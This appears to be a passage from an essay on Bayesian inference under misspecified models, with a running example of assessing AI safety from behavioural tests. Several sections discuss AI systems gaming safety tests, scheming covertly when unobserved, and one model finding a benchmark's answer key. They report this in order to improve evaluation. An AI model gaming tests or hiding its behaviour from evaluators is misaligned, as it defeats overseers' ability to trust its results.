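Suppose that a laboratory's instruments fail 30% of routine checks (all figures here are invented). One evaluator considers only two failure rates, 10% and 50%, and thinks them equally likely. Another also allows for 30%, but gives it a prior of one in a million. After 200 checks with 60 failures, the second evaluator's odds on 30% against 50% are about 28 to 1, and after 300 checks with 90 failures they are over 100,000 to 1. Given the same data, the first evaluator can never conclude that the rate is 30%.

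### Where beliefs settle instead

After 100 checks with 30 failures, however, the first evaluator is almost certain that half of all checks fail. Compared with a rate of 10%, a rate of 50% makes each failure five times as probable and each success five ninths as probable, so the likelihood ratio is 5³⁰ × (5/9)⁷⁰, or about 1,260. After 1,000 checks with 300 failures, the odds on this false hypothesis would be about 10³¹ to 1.

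Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens in general. Under certain conditions, beliefs end up confined to the listed hypotheses that are closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the true failure rate is *q* and a hypothesis puts it at *p*, the divergence is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

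The divergence measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much better the true rate predicts an average check than the hypothesis does. With a true rate of 30%, it is 0.1537 for the 10% hypothesis and 0.0823 for the 50% hypothesis. An average check adds the difference, 0.0714, to the logarithm of the odds of 50% against 10%. A hundred checks add about 7.14, and *e* to the power of 7.14 is about 1,260, the figure given above.

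Closeness in this sense differs from ordinary distance. The true rate of 30% is halfway between the two hypotheses, yet the evidence strongly favors 50%, and it would favor 50% at any true rate above about 26.8%.

*The Bayesian Way* states the theorem for a finite list of hypotheses. Each must have a positive prior and a finite divergence from the truth, and one must be strictly the closest. If two are equally close, beliefs need not settle. For example, suppose you toss a fair coin, but your list contains only a 40% and a 60% chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds on 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads would be ordinary, and it would give odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 on 60%. An equally ordinary surplus of 100 tails would give the same odds on 40%. As the surplus switched between heads and tails, you would keep moving between near-certainty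 in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

The closest hypothesis can also depend on what the learner chooses to observe. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to learners whose actions affect their data. For instance, an evaluator who trusts behavioural tests may keep running them and never commission the study that would expose the tests' flaw.

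A much richer model doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a similar result for very flexible models. If the truth lies some distance from everything in the model, all of the probability still stays inside the model. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by example that such results need stronger assumptions than the usual ones, so it may be hard to say where the probability will concentrate in a complicated model. Growing confidence therefore doesn't indicate that the list of explanations is complete. Some robust methods, such as tempered and coarsened posteriors, slow this growth, but they don't add the missing explanation.

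### The floor at 0.7

In the running example, a pass can never lower P(S) below its starting value of 0.7. Using a credal set over R doesn't help, because the same is true of each of its members. After the pass and U, the set gave a range of 0.722 to 0.964, all of it above 0.7.

An earlier variation got below this floor by assuming that unreliable tests were more common among unsafe systems. That assumption changes how S and R are related, which no choice of probabilities for R alone can do.

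The two-entry list leaves out tests that unsafe systems pass *more* often than safe ones. This could happen if unsafe systems recognise the tests and behave perfectly in them, while safe systems behave as usual and sometimes make clumsy mistakes that count against them. We can call these tests gamed. In this example, unsafe systems always pass gamed tests and safe ones pass 60% of the time. The evaluator gives the possibility that the tests are gamed a prior of 0.10 and scales the other priors down to 0.72 for reliable tests and 0.18 for random ones. The undercutting result U still has a probability of 0.03 if the tests are reliable and 0.12 if they are random, but 0.90 if they are gamed, assuming that gaming would be conspicuous enough for somebody to look into it.

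| Situation (invented figures) | At the start | After the pass | After the pass and U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, tests reliable | 0.504 | × 1 = 0.504 | × 0.03 = 0.01512 |
| Safe, tests random | 0.126 | × 0.9 = 0.1134 | × 0.12 = 0.01361 |
| Safe, tests gamed | 0.070 | × 0.6 = 0.042 | × 0.90 = 0.03780 |
| Unsafe, tests reliable | 0.216 | × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe, tests random | 0.054 | × 0.9 = 0.0486 | × 0.12 = 0.00583 |
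| Unsafe, tests gamed | 0.030 | × 1 = 0.030 | × 0.90 = 0.02700 |
| Total | 1 | 0.738 | 0.09936 |
| P(S) | 0.7 | 0.893 | 0.670 |
| Probability that the tests are gamed | 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.652 |

The pass still raises P(S) at first, from 0.7 to 0.893. U then lowers it to 0.670, which is below the range that the credal set produced. U is not direct evidence about the system, and without the pass it would have left P(S) at 0.7. It lowers P(S) here because it turns the pass from evidence for S into weak evidence against it. If the system had failed its tests, P(S) after U would be 0.789.

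More passes now make matters worse. In the two-entry model, P(S) was 0.900 for an evaluator who knew U and then saw ten passes instead of one. With the third entry, the same evidence gives 0.415, if the ten test outcomes are independent.

Berk's theorem explains why an evaluator with the shorter list would not discover the mistake. Suppose the tests are gamed and studies like U keep appearing. Such studies are more probable under "random" than under the other entry on the list, so the evaluator becomes certain that the tests are random, and P(S) settles at 0.7. With the longer list, P(S) would settle at 0.583.

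### How much weight the third possibility deserves

The result depends on the probability given to the alarming possibility, so a sceptic could object that anyone can name one, give it 10% and produce an alarming answer. The following table shows the result for different probabilities, always dividing the remainder between reliable and random tests in the original ratio of four to one.

| Prior that the tests are gamed (invented figures) | P(S) after the pass | P(S) after the pass and U |
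|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.927 | 0.831 |
| 0.01 | 0.924 | 0.795 |
| 0.05 | 0.910 | 0.715 |
| 0.10 | 0.893 | 0.670 |
| 0.20 | 0.860 | 0.631 |

The pass counts against safety once the prior probability of gaming exceeds 0.0625. Before U, the evaluator could have ignored a 5% chance of gaming with little harm, since including it changes P(S) by less than 0.02. After U, including it changes P(S) by more than 0.11. The result also depends on the 0.90 probability of U if the tests are gamed. With a prior of 0.10, the pass counts against safety only if that probability is above 0.54. If it were 0.30, the final P(S) would be 0.736, so the pass would still be weak evidence of safety.

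Published evidence doesn't determine how much prior weight to give the possibility that a model is gaming a safety test. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could let AI systems escape human control. Gaming a safety test requires at least two of these, situational awareness and strategic deception. The reviewers rated strategic deception "weakly plausible" and situational awareness "weakly implausible", and judged that no study gave strong grounds for expecting its findings to hold in real use. Their ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so an evaluator can't convert them into a prior. They also cover systems only up to mid-2025, and the UK AI Security Institute's later results on Claude Opus 4.6 are a reason to take situational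 awareness more seriously now.

### What average scores cannot reveal

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves that average scores can't show whether systems are gaming the tests, however many tests are run. The paper defines the "evaluation differential" as the rate of some behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in contexts that resemble ordinary use.

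The proof compares two systems, each scored half on test-like contexts and half on realistic ones. One always shows the behaviour in test-like contexts and never in realistic ones, while the other shows it half the time in both. Both average 0.5, but their differentials are 1 and 0. More runs would only make the estimate of that average more precise. The problem is similar to that of the single diagnostic test with no gold standard, where several unknowns had to be estimated from one observed rate. Many benchmarks contain no realistic contexts, which makes the problem worse than in the proof.

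Vishwarupe and colleagues then sort safety claims by how a known differential affects them. A claim that a system *can* do something still holds, because the test has shown it doing so. A claim about how often it does so in real use becomes weaker. A claim that a rate stays below some limit can be "inverted". In their example, a system schemes in 5% of tests and the developer claims a rate of at most 10% in use. If other evidence puts the differential at about −20 percentage points, the rate in use is about 5% + 20% = 25%, and the claim is false although the test result seemed to support it. When nobody can estimate the differential, Vishwarupe and colleagues call the claim undetermined.

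An inverted claim differs from the reversal in the running example. A system that schemes in 5% of tests and 25% of real tasks breaks the developer's limit, but its low test rate might still count in favor of safety if worse systems schemed more often in tests. For the pass itself to count against safety, unsafe systems must pass more often than safe ones. One system's differential can't establish that, so an evaluator would need to know how the differential varies between safe and unsafe systems.

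peralice's experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 gives a rough idea of what a measured differential looks like: −27 points for cheating, with and without the line announcing a benchmark. However, both versions were artificial tasks, and neither shows the rate in real use.

The same gap remains in the case that Vishwarupe and colleagues examine most closely, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme. Covert behaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation. When the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested, covert behaviour rose again, and when they introduced such reasoning, it fell. So awareness of being tested caused at least part of the improvement. It is still unclear whether the rate of covert behaviour in ordinary use would exceed an acceptable limit, because the published account sets no usable limit and ordinary use differs from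 a test with that awareness removed.

To fill this gap, they propose replaying the same tasks in contexts as close as possible to real use, then removing suspicious cues one at a time to see which change behaviour. If the auditor can't construct a defensible realistic version, the claim stays undetermined. This will sometimes be the final answer, because some tasks exist only as tests.

### Undercutters that nobody built in

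In the running example, the evaluator can respond to U only because they decided in advance how a pass depends on the reliability of the tests. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that Bayesian updating has trouble with undercutters whenever the person updating hasn't done this.

Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, illustrates the problem with a parent on the way home from work who doesn't know whether their daughter's new bicycle is green. A colleague has also claimed to have slipped a colour-distorting drug into the parent's afternoon coffee, and the parent doesn't know whether this was a joke. At first, the two questions are unrelated. Once the parent sees the bicycle and it looks green, evidence of the drug should reduce the parent's confidence that it is green.

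Suppose that the sight of the bicycle directly raises the probability that it is green. Richard Jeffrey's rule, which extends Bayes' rule to evidence that falls short of certainty, then gives the new probability of any other claim A as

P(A | green) × new P(green) + P(A | not green) × new P(not green)

The rule leaves the two conditional probabilities unchanged. If A is the claim about the drug, they were equal before the parent saw the bicycle, because the drug and the colour were independent. They are still equal afterwards, so the two claims are still independent, and learning about the drug does not change the parent's confidence that the bicycle is green.

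An evaluator can make the same mistake by recording only the conclusion of a test. Suppose the evaluator notes that the tests raised P(S) to 0.927 and treats this as the new evidence, without recording how the pass depended on R. S and R remain independent in the evaluator's model, so when U arrives, P(R) falls from 0.8 to 0.5 but P(S) stays at 0.927 instead of falling to 0.831. A safety case that carries forward a figure from an earlier review without the reasoning behind it would have this defect.

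The running example avoids the trap by treating the pass itself as a finding, with a probability that depends on both S and R. S and R start out independent, but the pass makes them dependent. After the pass, P(R) is 0.816 if the system is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. Similarly, the parent could update on the claim that the bicycle *looks* green. Miller notes that this works only if nothing could undercut that claim.

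Miller's own solution lets the experience change several probabilities at once, including those that connect the colour to the drug, and then applies Jeffrey's rule. Weisberg had objected to solutions of this kind because an updating rule is supposed to work out that connection itself. Miller replies that no version of Jeffrey's rule does this, since none specifies how an experience should fix its inputs, but he concedes that Bayesian theory explains less under his proposal.

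Others think the problem is less serious or propose a different solution. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, denies that the paradox threatens Bayesian updating or the two rival theories that Weisberg had extended it to. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, proposes a new rule for evidence whose meaning depends on which theory is true. Ordinary Bayesian updating is a special case of this rule.

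An evaluator has to think of an undercutter before estimating how much it matters. BrowseComp, a test of web research, shows how hard this can be. In March 2026, as Vishwarupe and colleagues recount, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had inferred from the style of the questions that it was taking a benchmark, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. An evaluator could have allowed for leaked answers in the training data and for badly marked questions without considering that the model might do this.

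### A catch-all hypothesis

The evaluator can add "something else" to the list. Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis. Abner Shimony suggested it in 1970 as a way to keep an open mind, and Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn later developed the idea into open-minded Bayesianism.

The difficulty is that "something else" makes no predictions. A listed hypothesis such as "the tests are random" gives a pass a probability of 0.9, but nobody can say how probable a pass is if the tests are faulty in a way that no one has thought of. Let τ be the prior of the catch-all and *x* the probability it gives to the evidence. A listed hypothesis with a share *p* of the remaining prior, which gives the evidence a probability *L*, then ends up with

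(1 − τ)*pL* / [(1 − τ) × (the sum of *pL* over all listed hypotheses) + τ*x*]

Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a numerical prior, and Wenmackers and Romeijn also leave *x* undefined, which makes the whole expression undefined. The evaluator can still compare two listed hypotheses, because the denominator is the same for both and cancels. The evaluator can also say that P(S) is 0.831 if the truth is on the list, but someone who has to approve or reject a release needs a probability that doesn't depend on that condition.

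One could try to give the catch-all a definite prior and allow it any likelihood. If we add such an entry to the two-entry model and assume that it is equally probable for safe and unsafe systems, it can give the pass and U together any probability from 0 to 1 for each kind of system.

| Prior of the catch-all (invented figures) | P(S) after the pass and U |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.770 to 0.857 |
| 0.05 | 0.589 to 0.914 |
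| 0.10 | 0.445 to 0.944 |

The ranges widen quickly because the listed hypotheses gave U such low probabilities. An unlisted hypothesis that made U certain would gain a lot of probability when U was observed. The catch-all removes the floor at 0.7, and with a prior of 0.05 the range already includes the three-entry answer of 0.670. But whether the answer is closer to 0.6 or to 0.9 depends on what the "something else" is, which the catch-all doesn't specify.

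### Adding the explanation afterwards

When someone thinks of a new explanation, the evaluator can move it from the catch-all to the list, give it a prior as if it had been there from the start, and recalculate. An evaluator with the two-entry list who hears about gaming only after U could give it a prior of 0.10 and revise P(S) from 0.831 to 0.670. This revision is a change to the model, not an application of Bayes' rule, since no new evidence has arrived.

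Many scientists work this way, and refusing to would mean keeping a list they know is incomplete. But people can shape a hypothesis to fit evidence they have already seen. A critic of the developer might choose a prior of 0.20 for gaming and get 0.631. The developer might choose 0.01 and get 0.795, or propose a different explanation of U in which the tests were fine.

*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that this freedom also deprives Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal of a guarantee that ordinary Bayesians have. Their forecasts will eventually match those of the true hypothesis if it is on the list. Under the proposal, an evaluator's forecasts may never do so if new hypotheses keep being added without end, each tailored to the data so far and wrong about what comes next.

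The paper offers a "forward-looking" version that restores a form of the guarantee. Roughly, data collected before someone proposed a new hypothesis don't count in its favor. Under one way of applying this to the example, gaming would keep its prior of 0.10 after U instead of rising to 0.652, and P(S) would be about 0.806. This protects against explanations tailored to the data, but it also discards the strongest reason to believe in gaming, which is that it predicted U far better than the alternatives did. A new study designed after someone had proposed the hypothesis could count in full, which is a good reason to run one.

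### Checking the model against its predictions

Bayes' rule compares listed hypotheses with each other, so it can't show that all of them are poor. The statistician George Box argued in 1980 that Bayesians therefore also need to criticize their models by checking whether the data look like something the model would have produced. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi later argued that in much good Bayesian practice, analysts fit a model, look for ways it fails and build a better one, instead of trusting the model with the highest probability.

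In the instrument example, such a check would show that the list was wrong. The 100 results give odds of 1,260 to 1 on a failure rate of 50%, but if the rate really were 50%, there would be 30 or fewer failures only about four times in 100,000. At a rate of 10%, 30 or more failures would be rarer still. An analyst who looked only at the odds would miss this and be confident in the 50% rate.

The check is much less useful for a single undercutting result. Under the two-entry model, U had a probability of 0.048 before the pass and about 0.052 after it. A result with so low a probability is a little surprising, but the probability is low partly because researchers might never have run the study, which has nothing to do with how tests fail.

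A better check would use a prediction that both explanations share. Whether the tests are reliable or random, safe systems should pass at least as often as unsafe ones. Suppose researchers tested 100 systems with planted flaws and 100 without, and all of the flawed systems passed but only 60 of the others did (again, invented figures). Reliable tests would have passed all 100 systems without flaws, and random tests would pass 60 or fewer of them less than once in a trillion trials. The evaluator would then have to look for a third explanation, although the result would apply to natural flaws only if planted flaws resemble them.

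A check can expose a missing explanation only if the explanation affects data that someone collects. The two systems in the proof by Vishwarupe and colleagues have identical averages, so no check on those averages could distinguish them. If the model fails a check, the evaluator knows that it is inadequate but has no new model from which to calculate P(S).

### An allowance for a flawed argument

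The evaluator can instead leave the model alone and allow for the chance that it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed this for estimates of catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

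An expert's report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument were flawed. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

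A one in a thousand chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and his co-authors also recommend asking separately whether the background theory, the model and the calculations are good enough for the purpose. In the running example, the arithmetic is easy to check and few people dispute Bayes' rule, so most of the doubt concerns the two-entry list.

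The allowance makes less difference to moderate probabilities. The two-entry model puts the probability that the system is unsafe at 0.169 after the pass and U. If the model has a 5% chance of being inadequate, and the system would then be as likely to be unsafe as safe, the figure rises only to 0.185, so P(S) falls from 0.831 to 0.815. For a safety case that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 100,000, a 1% chance of a flawed argument and a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case would multiply the risk by eleven. (These figures are invented.)

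Ord and colleagues answer the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower a risk. When the reported risk is extremely small, almost any other value would be higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. This reasoning does not apply to a P(S) of 0.831, where an unknown flaw could move the figure in either direction. P(X | not A) is also as hard to estimate as the likelihood of the catch-all, because estimating it requires judging how likely X is if the argument is wrong in some unspecified way. The allowance also has to change when evidence arrives. A fixed 5% would not reflect the main result of the three-entry example, where U raised the probability of the omitted explanation from about 0.10 to 0.65.

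Adding a second, independent argument reduces the allowance for error more than further work on the first. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. For an AI system, an argument from behavioural tests and an argument that the system is unable to cause serious harm might be close to independent. But if the evidence that it is unable to cause harm also comes from tests the system can recognise, one flaw could undermine both arguments.

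## Robust Bayesian methods and what each protects against

Robust Bayesian methods build caution into the calculation itself, whereas Ord and his co-authors correct the result of an ordinary calculation afterwards. Statisticians and engineers designed these methods for different faults: a prior that is slightly off, a prior that nobody can state in full, a model that does not fit the data, and claims that depend on each other in an unknown way. A method that guards well against one fault may offer no protection against another. As before, every figure for the running example is invented.

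### Contamination classes

An evaluator who thinks that a reliability prior of 0.8 is about right, but not exactly right, can use a contamination class. This is the set of all distributions of the form

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the base prior, ε is a small share of doubt, and Q can be any distribution at all. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, trace the class to the statisticians Peter Huber and James Berger. Berger and Mark Berliner applied it to priors in 1986.

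With a 10% share on R, P(R) can be as low as 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, if Q gives reliable tests probability 0, and as high as 0.82, if Q gives them probability 1. P(S) then lies between 0.900 and 0.934 after the pass, and between 0.800 and 0.841 after the pass and U. The precise answer of 0.831 is near the top of the final range because the 10% share can lower the base prior of 0.8 by 0.08 but raise it by only 0.02.

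This protects against small errors in the prior. It does not help much if the evaluator should have started at 0.5, since the class includes that prior only if the share is at least 37.5%. The result also depends on what the evaluator allows Q to change.

| What the 10% share covers (invented figures) | P(S) after the pass | P(S) after the pass and U |
|---|---|---|
| The prior for R only | 0.900 to 0.934 | 0.800 to 0.841 |
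| The joint prior for S and R | 0.817 to 0.937 | 0.633 to 0.871 |
| Everything, including the chances of a pass and of U | 0.806 to 0.937 | 0.213 to 0.957 |

When the share covers S and R together, Q can put all its weight on an unsafe system with unreliable tests. That lowers the starting value of P(S) and makes S and R dependent, so the floor at 0.7 disappears. When the share covers everything, Q can also make the pass and U certain for unsafe systems. The base model gives those two findings together a probability of only 0.038, so a 10% share that makes them certain outweighs it. Only this last version allows for an omitted explanation such as gamed tests, but its final range is too wide to be useful.

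Contamination classes are also prone to dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld proved that an observation with two outcomes dilates a claim whenever the contaminating share ε exceeds a threshold, which falls to zero if the observation and the claim are independent under the base distribution. In the running example, S and U are independent if there has been no pass. So if the share covers S and U together, learning whether U holds dilates S however small the share is. With a share of 10% and no pass, P(S) starts between 0.63 and 0.73. The interval widens to between 0.211 and 0.909 if researchers find U, and only slightly if they do not, to between 0.627 and 0.731.

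A density ratio class avoids this. It lets the odds on any claim differ from the base odds by up to a fixed factor in either direction, and Bayes' rule preserves that factor. With a factor of 1.5, P(S) lies between 0.894 and 0.950 after the pass and between 0.767 and 0.881 after U. Wasserman and Seidenfeld showed that, among a broad family of sets built around a uniform distribution, only density ratio classes are immune to dilation, so whether a set dilates depends more on its shape than on its size. The drawback for an evaluator worried about misspecification is that a density ratio class can't give weight to a possibility the base model rules out, because any factor times zero is still zero.

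### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software often can't justify even a base prior. They may have evidence for a few statements about how likely the software is to fail, but not for the shape of a whole distribution. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, credit Bishop and colleagues with introducing conservative Bayesian inference for this problem in 2011. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, considers every prior that fits those statements, and adopts the least favourable conclusion any of them gives.

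Suppose that an assessor is 90% sure that a program meets its target of failing on at most one demand in 10,000, and needs to be 95% sure that it fails on at most one in 1,000 (the figures are invented). After a run of demands without failure, the lowest confidence that fits these beliefs is

*aG* / [*aG* + (1 − *a*)*B*]

where *a* is the stated 90%, *G* is the lowest probability that any failure rate meeting the target gives to the clean run, and *B* is the highest probability that any unacceptable rate gives to it. The worst prior therefore puts 90% of its weight at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10% just above one in 1,000. Under this prior, confidence reaches 95% after 830 demands without failure.

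Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how much testing such caution can require. They considered software that acts only on demand, such as a nuclear power plant's protection system. In one case, the assessor wanted a probability of about 0.99 that the next 46 demands would all succeed. An assessor with a uniform prior over all failure rates would need 4,602 demands without failure. One who accepted only that prior's probabilities for three broad ranges of failure rate would need 46,861. If one demand had failed, the totals would be 9,229 and 52,320.

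The formula in the paper implies that, in the case with no failures, the worst prior allowed by the assessor's statements puts nearly all its weight on a failure rate of about one in 4,200. This rate is high enough to make a failure in the next 46 demands a real concern, but low enough to make the long record without failures plausible. The assessor's statements allow this prior, but nobody has to believe it. The required number of demands also depends on where the assessor draws the ranges. Moving the upper boundary of the middle range from one in 10,000 to one in 50,000 lowers the required number to about 39,000, and moving the boundary further to one in 100,000 raises the number to 40,440.

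In the running example, suppose the evaluator states that P(S) starts at 0.7, that the reliability prior is at least 0.5, and that U is at most ten times as probable if the tests are unreliable. The lowest P(S) is then 0.831 after the pass and 0.722 after U. These match the lower ends of the ranges that the credal set gave earlier, because the evaluator's statements define a credal set and conservative inference reports the lower probability.

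The prior that produces the worst case can change with the evidence, so an evaluator can't choose one "conservative prior" and use it for every result. After a pass, the worst case comes from the prior with the least trust in the tests. If the system had *failed* its tests, the credal set's lower probability of S after U would be 0.024, and it would come from the prior with the most trust in them.

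### When a worst case is not the worst

The method protects against wishful assumptions about a prior, but its guarantee holds only for the evidence and statistical model the assessor supplies. The lower bound of 0.722 is higher than the 0.670 that the three-entry model gave once it allowed for gamed tests.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an example in which leaving out detail makes a conservative method optimistic. A monitor in a self-driving car decides whether to override the car's plan. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by missing a danger. The assessor starts out 90% sure that the monitor meets a very strict target. After a long run without failure, the assessor is 95% sure that it meets a required bound, but then the monitor fails once.

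If the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, a limited number of further successes restores the assessor's 95% confidence, but if it records a false alarm, it's possible that no number will. A monitor that meets the target might make only the other kind of error, in which case it would never raise a false alarm. *G* is therefore zero, and so is the assessor's confidence. The assessor can avoid this by justifying a tiny minimum rate for each kind of failure, but after about 9 × 10¹¹ initial successes, recovery still takes about 10¹³ more, roughly a thousand times as many as with the less detailed log.

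The paper also covers the case where the assessor doubts that the monitor's successes are independent. As a clean record grows, confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, because an unreliable monitor could produce the same record during a long run of easy driving conditions. Similarly, the ten passes in the running example were worth no more than one if the model recognised the whole series of tests.

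A confidence of zero after one failure can be read as a sign that the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule out a terrible system. Salako and Muhammad (2025) make this argument about a similar case, and call it misguided to dismiss such a result as absurd. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it still leaves a regulator with a figure that may depend more on what the assessor forgot to state than on anything the system did.

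### Tempered and coarsened posteriors

Conservative inference usually takes the likelihoods as given. Tempering weakens them. Instead of multiplying the prior by the likelihood, the evaluator uses

prior × likelihood^*w*

and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A power *w* of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a power of 0 ignores the data. Statisticians often call *w* the learning rate. As Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains, they have mostly used powers below 1, to guard against overconfidence when the model is wrong.

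Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker gave a justification in 2016 that doesn't require a correct model. They treated updating as a compromise between staying close to the prior and fitting the data, with a loss function to measure the misfit. The best compromise is proportional to

prior × exp(−*w* × loss)

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this is the tempered posterior. Other losses can limit how much a single surprising observation counts.

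In the running example, a power of 0.5 gives P(S) = 0.924 after the pass and 0.879 after U. The undercutting result lowers P(S) by only 0.045, compared with 0.096 under Bayes' rule. Although the method is meant to prevent overconfidence, it leaves the evaluator more confident that the system is safe than Bayes' rule would.

Taking the square root of the likelihoods weakens U more than it weakens the pass. U had been four times as probable if the tests were unreliable, and is now only twice as probable. The pass gets most of its force from the assumption that reliable tests never pass unsafe systems, and that zero probability stays zero when raised to any positive power. As the power approaches zero, the effect of U disappears, but the pass still rules out one of the four possible situations, an unsafe system with reliable tests, so P(S) approaches 0.921.

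If reliable tests passed 5% of unsafe systems, Bayes' rule would give a P(S) of 0.912 after the pass and 0.824 after U, while tempering with a power of 0.5 would give 0.862 and 0.831. Tempering would then weaken both findings, and the two methods would almost agree after U. A bounded loss would have a similar effect, because it would stop a single pass from ruling anything out completely.

The result of tempering also depends on whether the evaluator applies the power before or after averaging over R, whereas Bayes' rule gives the same answer whether or not one averages first. If the evaluator averages first, the likelihood ratio for S is 5.44 for the pass alone and 2.11 for the pass and U together. Taking the square root of each ratio gives a P(S) of 0.845 after the pass and 0.772 after U is added.

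Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson's coarsened posterior starts from a different idea. Ordinary updating conditions on having observed exactly these data. Miller and Dunson condition on the model having produced data *close* to them, since a model that is only roughly right shouldn't have to match every detail. With a suitable measure of closeness, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with power

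α / (α + *n*)

where *n* is the number of observations and α sets how much data the evaluator is willing to trust the model with. However large the sample, it counts for no more than about α observations.

In the earlier example of the laboratory's instruments, Bayes' rule gave odds of about 10³¹ to 1 in favor of a wrong failure rate after 1,000 checks. With α set to 20, the odds would be about 4 to 1 and would hardly grow with more checks. If the only evidence were a pass and one study, the same α would leave the power close to 1 and make almost no difference.

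### A regression that ordinary Bayes got wrong

The best-known experimental case for tempering is a simple curve-fitting problem in Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017). They tossed a fair coin to generate each data point. On heads, they drew *x* at random between −1 and 1 and set *y* to random noise around zero. On tails, they placed the point at exactly (0, 0). The right curve is therefore a flat line at zero.

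The candidate models were polynomials of degree 0 to 50, all of which assumed the same amount of noise at every *x*. This was false, because the points at (0, 0) had no noise. The simplest model still contained the right answer, a flat line, and the prior gave that model substantial weight. But after 100 points, ordinary Bayes still fitted a curve with needless bends and predicted badly. Across the experiments, more data moved its weight towards worse and more complex models. Ordinary Bayes did very well when trained only on the noisy points, so the points that lay exactly on the flat line had caused the failure.

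An average of many bad curves can predict better than the best single curve, on the logarithmic scale that Bayes' rule uses. In this case the average had very little variance near *x* = 0, where half the data lay, although no single candidate could have low variance there and high variance elsewhere. The evidence therefore favoured the bad curves over the flat line, even though the flat line was the closest candidate to the truth and Berk's theorem might lead one to expect it to win.

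Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order for each of several powers. Before each new point, it calculates how well a single curve drawn at random from the tempered posterior would be expected to predict that point. It chooses the power with the best total score. Scoring curves individually removes the advantage gained by averaging them. In this experiment, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted very well. Standard Bayesian methods for choosing the power did not work, because they also favor the average and tend to choose a power close to 1.

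*Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) extended the approach to a wider class of models and found that it substantially outperformed ordinary Bayes in examples with simulated and real data. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in the supplement to their paper that the approach cannot solve some misspecification problems.

The experiment is good evidence that tempering can repair a model that contains a useful answer but describes the noise wrongly. The evaluator in the running example has a different problem, because if the tests are gamed, the two-entry model contains no good answer for tempering to recover. A power of 0.5 raises P(S) from 0.831 to 0.879, further from the three-entry model's 0.670.

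### Choosing the power

Statisticians still disagree about how to choose the power *w*. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) explains why the choice is unavoidable. In ordinary Bayesian updating, the probability model fixes how much each observation counts. A loss function does not fix this, so when one replaces the model, *w* becomes part of the user's preferences. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that the existing methods for choosing *w* reflect different goals. One straightforward method is to choose the value that performs best on held-out data.

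Several papers from 2026 propose or test rules for choosing the learning rate, the power to which the likelihood is raised. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) uses a generalised measure of distance between distributions. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) aims to reduce the computation required. Its rule needs between two and six fits of the model, while one rival needs 500 for each candidate power it checks.

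*Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) describes an experiment that multiplied a calibrated power by factors from a quarter to four. Smaller powers gave wide, conservative intervals, and larger ones gave intervals that missed the true value far too often. The paper proposes a method that doesn't use a power.

Analysts could also choose the power with a posterior predictive check, picking the value at which the model's predictions look most like the data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that one such check fails completely in a standard Gaussian model. If the noise level is known, every power gets the same score. If it is unknown and the analyst uses a standard reference prior, the check selects a power that doesn't depend on the data.

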